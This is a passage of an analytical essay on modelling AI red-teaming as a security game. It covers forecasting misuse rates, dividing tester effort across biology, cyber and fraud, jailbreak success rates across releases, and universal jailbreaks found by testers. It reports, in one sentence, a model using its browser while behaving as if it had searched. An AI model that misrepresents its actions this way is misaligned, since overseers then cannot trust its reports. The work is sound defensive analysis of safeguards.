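For common kinds of misuse, a developer can estimate the likelihood by counting cases. OpenAI forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 in every 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol by having the new model rewrite replies in past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. OpenAI picks the conversations at random, an automated audit looks for new kinds of bad behaviour in the rewritten replies, and AI graders with fixed instructions count each kind. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

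The simulation predicts ordinary misbehaviour fairly well. Among types of forbidden content whose rates later changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's tests with deliberately difficult prompts. But one GPT-5.4 fault, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search, was 21 times as common as predicted.

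OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.2 for the simulation behind the GPT-5.6 forecasts. If the true rate were 12 in 100,000, an error of that size would give an estimate of 10 or 14.4 in 100,000. However, the figure comes from simulating GPT-5.5, a model already in use, on its own past conversations and comparing the results with what it actually did. Forecasts for a new model can have larger errors.

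Even a perfect simulation would reveal little about rare catastrophes. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing such a failure. Finding no cases in a million is consistent with a rate of about three per million. At that rate, a service with a billion conversations a week would have about 3,000 cases a week.

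The sample is also poor evidence about serious attackers. It leaves out business accounts, software that connects directly to the model, temporary chats, and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data. Somebody planning a crime has good reason to use temporary chats or opt out of training. The simulation replays requests that people made to an older model, so it can't include anyone attracted by the new model's greater capability. It also counts bad replies without weighting them by harm, though one reply that helped start an epidemic would do more harm than a hundred thousand insults. Production data is therefore much more useful for estimating the payoff for fraud than for biology.

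### The dispute over terrorism risk

All the risk models above use the number of attempts as an input, and most assume an expert can estimate it in advance. A reader of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong forum post, objected in a comment that attacks may increase once they become profitable and decline as victims improve their defences. Terrorism analysts had a similar argument more than fifteen years ago.

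The US Department of Homeland Security completed a bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006 and asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review it. The council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical and statistical mistakes, and models far more detailed than the data could support. The reviewers also questioned the use of fixed probabilities for terrorists' choices, because an intelligent enemy could change those choices after seeing the defences. The department replied that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later versions.

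Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended the use of probabilities, arguing that expected harm is a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They said that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, whether it concerns terrorists, storms or machinery. Their argument has some merit, because a government that buys vaccines instead of scanners is already making a judgment about what terrorists will probably do, and it may as well state the probabilities explicitly.

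Brown and Cox replied with an example in which writing down the odds of each attack makes those odds wrong. Experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns the ranking and chooses the third attack, avoiding the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The attacker would do the same with any ranking, so the attacks the experts rank as most likely never happen.

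Ezell complained that Brown and Cox had only repackaged limitations he and his colleagues had already acknowledged. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that he hadn't addressed their technical points. They added that asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know can be "worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts don't.

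Brown and Cox make the stronger argument about which target an attacker will choose, because that choice depends on the defence. A security game calculates the choice instead of asking experts to predict it. But the game still needs expert estimates of how many people an epidemic would kill or how often a novice's experiment would fail, which don't change when a developer moves its testers. It also needs an estimate of the number of attackers, which depends partly on the defence. A developer should therefore ask experts how severe the harm would be and how much a model would raise an attacker's chance of success, but be very wary of asking them which category attackers will pick next year.

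### Dividing effort when the payoffs are uncertain

Brown and Cox suggest that a defender who can't settle on one set of probabilities should list all the plausible ones and choose the defence whose worst result is least bad, an approach called worst-case or robust optimisation. In their example with plans A and B, the defender may not know whether the attacker can find out in advance which plans would work. The attacker might be able to check neither plan, only B, or both. In these three cases, protecting heavily against B would leave 60,000, 180,000 or 342,000 expected deaths, while protecting lightly against both plans would leave 120,000, 144,000 or 144,000. Light protection has the better worst case, so a cautious defender chooses it without having to decide what the attacker knows.

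A developer can treat payoffs in the same way. In the earlier three-category example, the losses were 100 in biology, 40 in cyber and 10 in fraud. Suppose the developer is now unsure whether its model adds all 100 of the biological loss or only 20. The other two losses stay the same, and the attacker knows the true figures.

Under worst-case optimisation, the developer plans for a loss of 100, since a higher loss is never better for it. The alternative is minimax regret, where the developer chooses the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the loss a plan leads to and the lowest loss the developer could have achieved had it known the truth.

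| Plan (biology, cyber) | Loss if biology is 20 | Loss if biology is 100 | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plan for 20 (0.33, 0.67) | 13.3 | 66.7 | 38.1 |
| Worst case: plan for 100 (0.71, 0.29) | 28.6 | 28.6 | 15.2 |
| Minimax regret (0.61, 0.39) | 24.2 | 39.5 | 10.9 |

The worst-case plan guarantees a loss of no more than 28.6. But if the model turns out to add little in biology, the attacker chooses cyber and the developer loses more than twice what it needed to. Minimax regret moves a tenth of the total coverage from biology to cyber, which makes the loss smaller if biology is 20 but considerably larger if it is 100. Worst-case planning seems more sensible when the high estimate is credible and the harm would be irreversible, while minimax regret is easier to defend when the high estimate is one of several reasonable guesses.

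Neither method removes the need for judgement, because somebody has to decide where the range ends. If the top estimate for biology were 1,000, minimax regret would give biology 0.94 of the coverage, almost as much as worst-case planning would. Whoever proposes the highest estimate therefore has a great deal of influence over the result of both methods. A developer could limit that influence by requiring evidence for the ends of the range as well as for the best guess.

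A red team can also use the game to decide which estimates are worth improving. Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it can't change a decision. In the worst-case plan, fraud gets no coverage whether its loss is 5 or 25, so a study that narrowed that estimate wouldn't change how effort is divided. But if a trial showed that biology's loss was 20, biology's coverage would fall from 0.71 to 0.33, freeing more than a third of the total effort for cyber.

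## How red-teaming effort turns into protection

Unlike a guard at a shop door, a tester who spends a day attacking a model's biology safeguards protects nothing that day. The work leads to lasting protection only if the tester finds a weakness, the developer's repair closes it, and the repair still works months later. If these steps have a 60%, 80% and 90% chance of success, a day of testing has a 43% chance of doing so.

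Testing has one big advantage over patrolling, because a guard protects a door only while standing near it, whereas the biology repairs remain when a tester moves on to cyber. A developer therefore can't read its coverage off a schedule, as the airport police could, and has to work out how much protection each day of testing adds.

### How long it takes to repair everything

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model this process directly. They describe a defence by the set of attacks it stops. An attack can be a prompt, a whole conversation, or a prompt together with the tools the model can use. In each round of testing, somebody reports attacks that still work, and the developer updates its safeguards. Majumdar and Chavan make three assumptions:

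- The developer repairs every reported weakness before the next round.
- Later updates never undo a repair.
- In every round, testers have at least a probability ε (epsilon) of finding any given attack that still works.

An attack then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of N attacks survives is at most N(1 − ε)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. So the developer is certain to stop all N attacks eventually, and the expected number of rounds this takes is at most N/ε.

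With 100 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, N/ε is 10,000 rounds, which is a very loose upper bound. A tighter version of the bound gives about 558 rounds, and about 760 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of having stopped every attack.

An earlier proof showed that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every possible attack. Majumdar and Chavan avoid that result because their defence keeps changing and the list of attacks is at first finite. Their theorem gives three conditions that are sufficient for testing to work. It is not evidence that any developer meets them, and each can easily fail.

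### Repairing one attack or a whole family

Suppose a tester tries one of the 100 attacks at random each round, and may pick one the developer has already fixed. Early on, almost every try finds something new. When only k attacks still work, the average wait for the next discovery is 100/k rounds. Adding up these waits gives an expected total of 519 rounds to find all 100 attacks.

The first 50 repairs take about 69 of those rounds and the last 50 take about 450, including 100 for the final attack. Random testing therefore has diminishing returns even if the testers never get tired or run out of ideas.

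Now suppose the attacks fall into ten families of ten attacks each, and one repair closes a whole family. The tester needs to hit each family only once, so the expected total falls from 519 rounds to 29. Doubling the speed of testing would cut it only to about 260. A developer with a long list of findings may therefore gain much more by having engineers look for what the findings have in common than by hiring more testers.

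Family repair keeps its advantage even when many attempts fail. If each attempt has a 50% chance of working, and failed attempts don't damage earlier repairs, the expected total doubles to 59 rounds. But a family that testers rarely reach can still delay completion. If testers find one of the ten families only once in 1,000 rounds on average, finishing will take at least 1,000 rounds on average, even if every repair works.

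Broad repairs also tend to block harmless requests. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, and that its classifiers would keep blocking some benign uses as a result. The broadest repair would be to refuse every request, so a developer has to weigh wrongly refused requests against the protection gained.

### When new attacks keep arriving

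The list of possible attacks grows each time a developer lets its model handle longer conversations or use new tools. Majumdar and Chavan show that, if the list keeps growing, the developer can still be certain to stop each attack eventually, but there may never be a time when it has stopped them all.

A developer can fix every attack it finds and still be exposed most of the time. Suppose a new attack becomes possible every Monday and the developer blocks it every Friday. Anyone who tries between Monday and Friday will find an attack that works, so the developer is exposed for four days out of every seven.

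An attacker's opportunities depend on how many weaknesses are open at once. On average, this number equals the rate at which new weaknesses appear multiplied by how long each stays open. If two appear each week and each stays open for three weeks, about six will be open at any time. The developer can reduce that number by finding and repairing weaknesses faster, or by adding new features more slowly.

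Testing can also taper off too quickly. If the chance of finding a particular weakness is 10% in the first month and halves every month after that as the developer moves its specialists elsewhere, the chance that the developer never finds it is about 81%. If the monthly chance is instead 10% divided by the month number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the developer is certain to find the weakness eventually, although it could take a very long time. Majumdar and Chavan conclude that having a specialist team isn't enough if the developer hardly ever uses it.

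Developers can also find weaknesses through reports of real misuse and use them to prevent a repeat. However, these reports arrive only after the first victim has been harmed. That may be tolerable for fraud, but a developer can't plan to discover weaknesses related to biological weapons this way.

### Whether repairs last

Developers retrain their models often, and retraining can weaken old protections. OpenAI reports a small example in biology. On its tests of the most severe requests, GPT-5.5 gave a safe response 95.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94.3%. On requests that could serve either research or harm, the rate fell from 92.6% to 91.1%. The share of harmless requests that the models answered rose from 91.7% to 98.9%.

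That may have been a good trade, since other safeguards surround the model and biologists need their questions answered. But it goes against the assumption that protection only accumulates. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks that every new version must block and harmless requests that it must let through. OpenAI already reruns old jailbreaks against new models. Rerunning old attacks can confirm that they still fail, but not that close variants of them do.

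*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) offers some evidence of how protection changes between releases. Franco ran the same two kinds of automated attack against three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges rated the reply harmful.

| Attacks that succeeded | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
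|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Crime and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Physical safety | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| All ten categories | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst overall. Franco emphasises that successful child-safety attacks of one kind fell from 76 against Fable 5 to 41 against Fable 5.1, and treats this as evidence that targeted repairs work. But successful attacks of the other kind rose from 1 to 34, so the total fell only from 77 to 75. If Anthropic did aim a repair at child safety, it seems to have stopped some attacks of the first kind while more of the second kind succeeded.

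The exact rates are less reliable than the general pattern. Franco used a newer attack model on Fable 5.1 than on the other two models, which could have inflated its scores, and didn't rerun the older tests to check. Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the prompts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1, and an empty reply can't be harmful. The tests left out Anthropic's production safeguards, and nobody checked a large sample of the judges' verdicts by hand.

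The choice of judge can also greatly change the measured success rate. One of Franco's five judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed 20% of the suspected successes it reviewed, while the other four confirmed between 58% and 67%. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* found the lowest success rates for physical harm, but it relied on that same Gemini model alone to classify its results and acknowledges that another classifier could have produced completely different rates. If a developer compares one study's biology rate with another study's fraud rate, the difference could easily come from the judges rather than the harm categories.

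None of Franco's 55 subcategories is specifically about biological weapons either, so a developer can't use the results to decide how to split its time between biology and cyber. But they are a fairly good reason to retest every category at each release, because the model's weakest category may have changed since the last release.

### Dividing 100 expert-days

With one more assumption, a developer can use all this to divide testing time. Suppose each day of expert work in a category has the same small chance, k, of closing each remaining weakness. After h days, the share of weaknesses still open is about exp(−kh). If k is 0.02, the first day closes 2% of them, the first 35 days close half, and the next 35 close half of the rest.

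This k combines the chance of finding a weakness with the chance that the repair works and lasts. It would halve if weaknesses became twice as hard to find, or if half the repairs failed. The figures below are again illustrative, because no developer has published enough data to estimate k for even one category.

In the earlier example, a successful attack causes a loss of 100 in biology, 40 in cyber and 10 in fraud. Suppose the probability that an attack succeeds equals the share of weaknesses still open, and the developer has 100 expert-days. An adaptive attacker would begin with biology, so the first 46 days go there and bring its expected loss down to 40, level with cyber. The developer splits the other 54 days equally between the two. In total, biology gets about 73 days and cyber 27, and an attack on either has an expected loss of 23.3. Fraud would get time only if the budget exceeded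 184 days.

If the losses came from three equally frequent kinds of accident, the best division would be the same. In the basic game, by contrast, the best answer to accidents was to put everything into biology. With diminishing returns, each day in biology saves less than the one before, and after 46 days, a day in cyber saves as much as another day in biology.

The two answers also differ when testing is more productive in one category than another. Biology may well be slower to test, since judging whether an answer is dangerous requires a specialist and perhaps a laboratory. Suppose k is 0.01 in biology and still 0.02 in the other two categories.

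| Days on biology, cyber and fraud | Loss against an adaptive attacker | Average loss if accidents are equally frequent |
|---|---:|---:|
| 97, 3, 0 (best against an attacker) | 37.8 | 28.6 |
| 74, 26, 0 (best against accidents) | 47.7 | 27.2 |
| Equal shares | 71.7 | 32.4 |

The division hardly changes when the developer is guarding against accidents. Each day in biology now closes a smaller share of the weaknesses, but more of them are left to close, and these effects nearly cancel. An adaptive attacker changes the division much more. Biology then gets almost all the days, because making it as unattractive to the attacker as cyber takes far more days, and further work on cyber achieves nothing until then.

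So slow progress in biology can be a reason to spend more time on it. In this example, a red-team manager who moved budget from biology to cyber because the biologists reported few findings and cyber findings came quickly would be moving it in the wrong direction. The move would be right if the losses came mainly from accidents and the difference in productivity were much larger.

At some point, though, adding days becomes a poor way to reduce losses. If k in biology were only 0.005, all 100 days would go there and the expected loss would still be 60.7. Doubling k, perhaps through better repairs, would reduce the loss to 37.8, which is about as much as doubling the budget to 200 days would, since that would reduce it to 37.4.

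The weakest assumption in this calculation is probably that an attacker gets only one try. If a fifth of the techniques an attacker might use still work, an attacker who tries ten at random has an 89% chance of at least one success. With repeated tries, expected losses would fall much more slowly at first than exp(−kh), and the last few repairs would matter much more. Banning accounts after a few suspicious attempts helps by limiting the number of tries.

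The value of an expert-day also depends on the tester. SC Media reported that a public bug bounty for Claude Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work, but produced no universal jailbreaks and only two that worked on a specific task. The Decoder reported that the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The two models come from different companies, so some of the gap may reflect better safeguards on Fable 5. Even so, 1,000 hours from volunteers may not be worth more than a few days from the best testers.

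### Universal jailbreaks link the categories

The division of 100 days treats biology, cyber and fraud as separate problems, which is wrong if one jailbreak works in all three. Suppose the biology and cyber safeguards each fail 10% of the time. Both fail at once only 1% of the time if their failures are unrelated, but 10% of the time if the same jailbreak defeats both. Anyone who has that jailbreak can then choose the more harmful category.

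OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 show how hard this kind of weakness is to eliminate. The best universal jailbreak from its automated search didn't noticeably weaken the model's abilities. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the hacking tasks in CyberGym, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks, which fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI also fixed everything the four private testing organisations found before launch.

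The UK AI Security Institute tested the same safeguards over several rounds, with information that ordinary attackers don't have. In every round it found new universal jailbreaks for cyber, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one, and the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

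The fall from 10% to 0% is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can repair a known attack, but weak evidence that it had blocked the whole family of related attacks. The institute's results look more like the slow case in Majumdar and Chavan's example, in which each repair removes one attack and leaves related ones working. The results don't prove this, because even broad repairs can leave many families open. A useful test would be whether the institute needed longer to find a jailbreak in each successive round, but OpenAI doesn't report those times.

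It can also be hard to confirm that a repair works. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the six-hour jailbreak, but The Decoder reported that a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version.

OpenAI has somewhat better evidence of broad repairs for GPT-6 Astra. It tested the model against attackers that adapt over a conversation and were quite different from those used in training. Astra passed only if it resisted every attempt in the attacker's budget. This is a demanding standard, since a model that resists 98% of independent attempts would resist all 50 in a budget of 50 only 36% of the time. Astra did better than earlier models, which suggests that its training protected it against more than the attacks it covered.

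The categories are probably linked closely in some layers of protection and loosely in others, though these results don't settle the question. The jailbreaks the institute found were universal within cyber, and OpenAI doesn't say whether they also worked in biology. Every category shares the model's own refusals, but some classifiers cover only one category. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two would be less likely to fail together.

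Even partial links change how a developer should spend its time. In the earlier example, the developer had 100 expert-days and k was 0.02 in every category. If it can also do general jailbreak testing that removes 1.5% of the remaining risk in every category each day, its best plan is to spend 46 days on biology, which brings it level with cyber, and 54 on general testing. The expected loss from the attacker's best option then falls from 23.3 to 17.7. The loss from an attack on fraud falls from 10 to 4.4, even though no days are devoted to fraud specifically.

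General testing is the better choice here because, once biology and cyber carry equal risk, the developer has to split specialised work between them, and a day split this way lowers the risk in each by only 1%. A day of general testing is better if it is more than half as effective in each category as a full day specialised in that category. With three categories at equal risk, it would need to be only more than a third as effective.

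Developers don't know these rates, and general testing can't replace specialists altogether. Someone still has to recognise a dangerous answer about a virus.

### When to keep testing

Security researchers faced a similar question about penetration testing, in which a company pays people to break into its computer systems and report how they did it. *Optimal Information Security Investment with Penetration Testing* (Böhme and Félegyházi, 2010) models a system with many weak points. Each round, an attacker exploits the one that is cheapest to attack, and the defender then learns about it and repairs it. Before the attack, the defender can also pay for a test that has probability p of revealing the next weak point.

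Suppose 12 weak points are easy enough to exploit to be worth attacking. Without testing, the defender suffers 12 attacks before it has repaired them all. If it tests every round and the tests always succeed, it suffers six. If they succeed half the time, it suffers eight on average.

Böhme and Félegyházi prove that once a defender starts testing, it should continue until no profitable attack remains. A successful test saves the cost of one attack, whether the test comes early or late. It also makes the defender pay for a protection earlier than it otherwise would, but the extra cost of paying early shrinks as fewer weak points remain. So if the first test was worth its price, the later ones will be too. They note that managers commonly make the mistake of stopping after the first round because finding some problems gives them a false sense of security.

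In the model's numerical example, a defender that can test should also protect fewer components at the start, because it can use the money to find out which ones need protecting. The model extends one by Böhme and Moore (2010), in which a defender may do best to wait and learn from attacks where protection is needed. Waiting makes sense only when the defender can tolerate a successful attack, so the argument could apply to minor fraud but not to a pandemic.

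The rule against stopping optimistically assumes that repairs always work and that the number of weak points is limited, so a persistent defender eventually reaches a secure state. An AI developer whose model keeps gaining abilities may never reach that state, so it needs another way to decide how much testing is enough.

### When full deterrence costs too much

In the second half of their paper, Majumdar and Chavan model a weakness that neither side has found yet. The developer searches for it at a rate m. The attacker sees how much the developer has invested, then decides how hard to search and pays for that effort in advance. If the developer finds the weakness first, the attacker loses the opportunity. If the attacker finds it first, he profits until the developer notices and repairs it. This happens at a rate μ (mu), so the attack lasts 1/μ on average.

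A third number, θ (theta), measures how attractive the search is. It equals the attacker's gain per unit of time, multiplied by how quickly a unit of effort finds weaknesses, divided by the cost of that effort. When the attacker chooses his best level of effort, the probability of a successful attack is

1 − √(mμ/θ).

Once m times μ reaches θ, the probability is zero, because searching would cost the attacker more than he could expect to gain.

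If m and μ are both 1 and θ is 4, the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling the developer's discovery rate reduces this to 29%, and quadrupling it makes the attacker give up. Doubling the speed of repair also reduces the attacker's success rate to 29%, and halves the length of each successful attack.

Better testing can make an attacker work harder for a while. With the same θ and repair speed, raising m from 0.25 to 1 increases the attacker's effort by a third, because he now has a faster rival in the race. His chance of success still falls from 75% to 50%. A rise in attempted jailbreaks after a developer improves its testing therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the testing has failed.

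Fully deterring the attacker isn't always worth the money. Let L be the developer's loss per unit of time while an attack continues, and let m₀ be the developer's current discovery rate. If m₀ is too low to deter the attacker, full deterrence is the best policy only if a unit of discovery costs no more than L/(2θ), or a unit of repair speed costs no more than Lm₀²/(2θ²).

In Majumdar and Chavan's main example, L is 8, θ is 4, and both rates start at 1. Deterrence is then worthwhile if discovery costs at most 1 per unit or repair at most 0.25. If they cost 1.5 and 2 instead, doing nothing leaves an expected loss of 4.0, and full deterrence costs 3.43. The best plan is to improve discovery a little and repair rather more, which leaves the attacker a one in three chance of success and brings spending and expected losses to a total of 3.03. The developer could stop every attack, but the last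 part of that protection would cost more than the losses it prevents.

Faster repair can be valuable even when it doesn't prevent any attacks. In another of their examples, a developer that can pay only for discovery and one that can also pay for faster repair both face a 58% chance of a successful attack, but the second has an expected 0.25 units of time under attack, compared with 0.58 for the first. This is a good argument for funding OpenAI's round-the-clock programme to investigate and address new jailbreaks.

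These numbers are illustrative, and Majumdar and Chavan didn't fit them to real attacks. The formula still suggests that different harm categories call for different policies. A fraudster gains about as much as the victims lose and needs few resources to try, so θ is large compared with L, and a developer would often do best to reduce fraud without trying to eliminate it. The case for full deterrence is much stronger for biological attacks, where the loss far exceeds any gain to the attacker.

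Biology fits the formula badly in another respect, however. The formula measures harm by how long an attack lasts, which assumes that a repair ends the harm. This is reasonable for a criminal who needs the AI model every day. OpenAI expects that someone making a biological weapon would also need repeated help with problems at many different steps, so a quick repair could still interrupt the project. But once the attacker has the last answer he needs, repairing the safeguard does nothing to stop the epidemic. For the worst biological harms, a developer should therefore place much more value than the formula implies on finding weaknesses before attackers do, and much less on repairing them quickly afterwards.

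## How attackers choose: perfect rationality and its alternatives

The attacker in the calculations so far compares every option correctly and always takes the best one. Majumdar and Chavan also assume this when their attacker decides how hard to search for a weakness. Game theorists call such a player perfectly rational, a standard that even a sensible person fails to meet by misreading the odds. The term describes only how well someone pursues a goal, whatever the goal is, so a terrorist can be perfectly rational.

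The payoffs determine how much an attacker's mistakes matter to a defender. In the three-category example, the equalised division leaves an expected loss of 28.6 each in biology and cyber, and 10 in fraud. The game is zero-sum, so an attacker who makes a mistake chooses fraud and does less damage. The developer's expected loss can't exceed 28.6, whatever the attacker does.

A defender has no such guarantee when the two sides value targets differently, because a choice that is poor for the attacker can still be terrible for the defender. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which people chose one of eight gates to rob. At one gate, a robber gained only 1 point for succeeding and lost 10 if caught, so two of the defensive plans almost never guarded it. About a tenth of the players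 chose it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points each time one succeeded.

The defender can also do worse when the attacker overlooks a small difference between targets. In the Coast Guard example with two targets, the defender got 2.18 by making target 2 slightly better for the attacker than target 1. If the attacker doesn't notice the 0.06 difference and is equally likely to attack either target, the defender gets 1.43.

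### Quantal response

Quantal response is a model of choice in which people choose better options more often, but not always. If Uᵢ is the attacker's expected payoff from target i, after allowing for its coverage, the probability that he attacks it is

qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λUⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the targets. A costly mistake is therefore less likely than a cheap one. The number λ (lambda) measures how sensitive the attacker is to differences in payoff. When λ is 0, he ignores payoffs and every target is equally likely. When λ is very large, he almost always picks the best target, like a perfectly rational attacker.

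Suppose λ is 0.1 in the three-category example and the developer uses the equalised division. The attacker's expected gain is 28.6 from biology, 28.6 from cyber and 10 from fraud, so he chooses them 46%, 46% and 7% of the time. The developer's expected loss is 27.2, slightly less than against a perfectly rational attacker.

In this example, a developer that knew λ, and so could model the attacker's mistakes correctly, would raise biology's coverage from 0.71 to 0.75. That would reduce the expected loss by only half a point, to 26.7. The loss falls because each unit of coverage removes more loss in biology than in cyber, and this attacker doesn't fully switch to cyber in response.

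The effect of λ depends on the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten, so a λ of 0.1 when the largest payoff is 100 describes the same attacker as a λ of 1 when the largest payoff is 10. A developer who takes λ from another study therefore needs to convert it to their own payoff scale.

Quantal response also avoids assuming that an indifferent attacker will choose the target that is better for the defender. If two targets are worth the same to him, he attacks each equally often at every λ. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) simulated a defender placing decoys in computer networks with real, publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, and found that this treatment of ties mattered more than they had expected. They had expected the quantal response plan to spread the decoys over more machines, but for moderately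 rational attackers it was nearly the same as the standard plan.

Most of the quantal response plan's advantage came from ties. Several machines had the same flaw and were worth the same to the attacker, but attacks on them hurt the defender by different amounts. The standard analysis assumed the attacker would choose the least harmful one. The quantal response plan gave the defender 46% to 175% more across 144 scenarios in which the defender had misjudged the attacker. All the attackers were simulated, but the same problem would arise for any defender who assumes that an indifferent attacker will choose the least harmful target. The most damaging attacker had a λ of about 0.5, so a moderately confused attacker did more harm than a perfectly rational one.

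### How PROTECT got its λ

There were no past attacks from which to estimate λ for PROTECT, the Coast Guard's patrol scheduler in Boston. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with a λ of 4 would nearly always choose the same target, while one with a λ of 0.5 would choose almost at random. Neither extreme seemed plausible, and Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour advised using a broad range, so the designers settled on 0.5 to 4 (An, Shieh and colleagues, *PROTECT*, 2012).

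They then worked out the best patrol plan for various values in the range and tested each plan against simulated attackers from the whole range, treating every λ as equally likely. The plan for a λ of 1.5 did best on average, so PROTECT used 1.5. That value depends on a guess about which attackers were likely, and a different guess would have produced a different value. An and colleagues call the choice of λ "a complex issue".

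Across the whole range from 0.5 to 4, this plan did better in simulation than one built for a perfectly rational attacker. Two plans based on random choice did well only against attackers who chose at random. The comparison favored quantal response because every simulated attacker followed its formula. Against a perfectly rational attacker, no plan can do better than the one built for that attacker.

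The test with patrol errors is more persuasive. Crews get called away, so the researchers let each target's actual coverage differ from the plan by up to 0.1 or 0.2. PROTECT's plan did better than the plan for a perfectly rational attacker at every λ they tried, up to 6. The rational-attacker plan leaves many targets equally exposed, so an error probably weakens at least one of them and creates a new best target. PROTECT's plan usually had only one most exposed target. A red team has at least as much reason to worry about errors, because it can only estimate how much coverage a week of testing has added.

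### Experiments with human attackers

Yang and colleagues tested these ideas on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Guards stood at three of the eight gates. Players saw the probability that each gate had a guard and the points they could win or lose there, then chose a gate. The researchers tried ten defensive plans on each of seven sets of payoffs, and 80 to 91 people played each combination of plan and payoffs. Players earned 50 cents plus a cent per point.

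Players passed over the gate with the highest expected payoff in about two-thirds of their choices. In six of the seven sets, plans based on quantal response gave the defender a better average result than the plan for a perfectly rational attacker, and the difference was statistically significant. Both models predict the same gate as the most likely choice, but quantal response was much better at predicting how the other players would spread out. The fitted λ was 0.55, and data from an earlier experiment gave 0.76.

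Yang and colleagues also tried prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's psychological account of how people handle risk. In it, people overweight small probabilities and feel a loss about 2.25 times as strongly as an equal gain. Plans based on it generally did worse than those based on quantal response. This may be because the version the team tested predicts that everyone facing the same gates will choose the same one, and about 71% of players chose a different gate.

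A better model came from dropping expected payoffs altogether. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, proposed subjective utility quantal response. It keeps the quantal response formula but replaces λUᵢ with a weighted sum of what the player sees,

w₁xᵢ + w₂Rᵢ + w₃Pᵢ,

where xᵢ is the coverage, Rᵢ the attacker's reward and Pᵢ the penalty, a negative number. From 33 people playing ten games, they estimated weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. The new model's predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices in 51% of 100 other sets of payoffs, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

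These weights imply that people care strongly about getting caught. If a gate's coverage rises from 0.2 to 0.3, its reward has to rise by about 2.7 points for the gate to stay as attractive. If the reward and penalty were 5 points each, someone calculating expected payoffs would need a rise of only 1.4. If people who misuse AI are similar, a moderate improvement in a safeguard could deter more of them than an expected-payoff calculation would predict. But players in the experiment could see the coverage on a screen, which no real attacker can do.

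People playing online for small payments may not choose targets as professional attackers do, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the game with 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The experts had a λ of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers. At those values, given two targets whose payoffs differ by one point, the experts would choose the better one 71% of the time and the online workers 68%. The new model's plan beat the one for a perfectly rational attacker in all 22 sets of payoffs, 19 of them by a significant margin. This is good evidence that expertise alone doesn't make people perfectly rational, though an intelligence officer has less reason to think hard in a short game than when planning a real operation.

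### Attackers who learn from success and failure

A single game can't show how attackers adapt. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues had people play poachers on a map of 25 cells guarded by nine rangers, over five rounds spread across several weeks. Each version of the experiment started with 42 to 49 people, and on average 38 finished all five rounds. After each round, the researchers used the players' choices to update the patrols.

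Players who succeeded chose a similar cell in the next round 75% of the time, compared with 52% for players who failed. Players also misjudged probabilities in the opposite way to what prospect theory predicts, treating low and medium coverage as lower than it was and high coverage as higher.

Kar and colleagues built both habits into a model called SHARP. Like Nguyen and colleagues' model, it starts from a weighted sum, but it adjusts the coverage for the players' misjudgement. It also gives each kind of cell an attractiveness score, which ranges from −1, if every past attack there failed, to 1, if every one succeeded. A high score gives more weight to the animals in a cell and less to the coverage. If players have never attacked a kind of cell, its score comes from the most similar kinds they have attacked.

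SHARP also gives less weight to early data. The scores have a quarter of their full effect after the first round, a third after the second, half after the third and their full effect after the fourth. SHARP beat every other model in every round, but it did significantly worse without this discount.

Milind Tambe, whose group helped build PROTECT, co-authored all these papers, and each reported that its own new method performed best. Their shared finding that many people fail to choose the target with the highest expected payoff probably deserves the most trust. The experiments are much less consistent about which model should replace perfect rationality.

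### Planning without a model of behaviour

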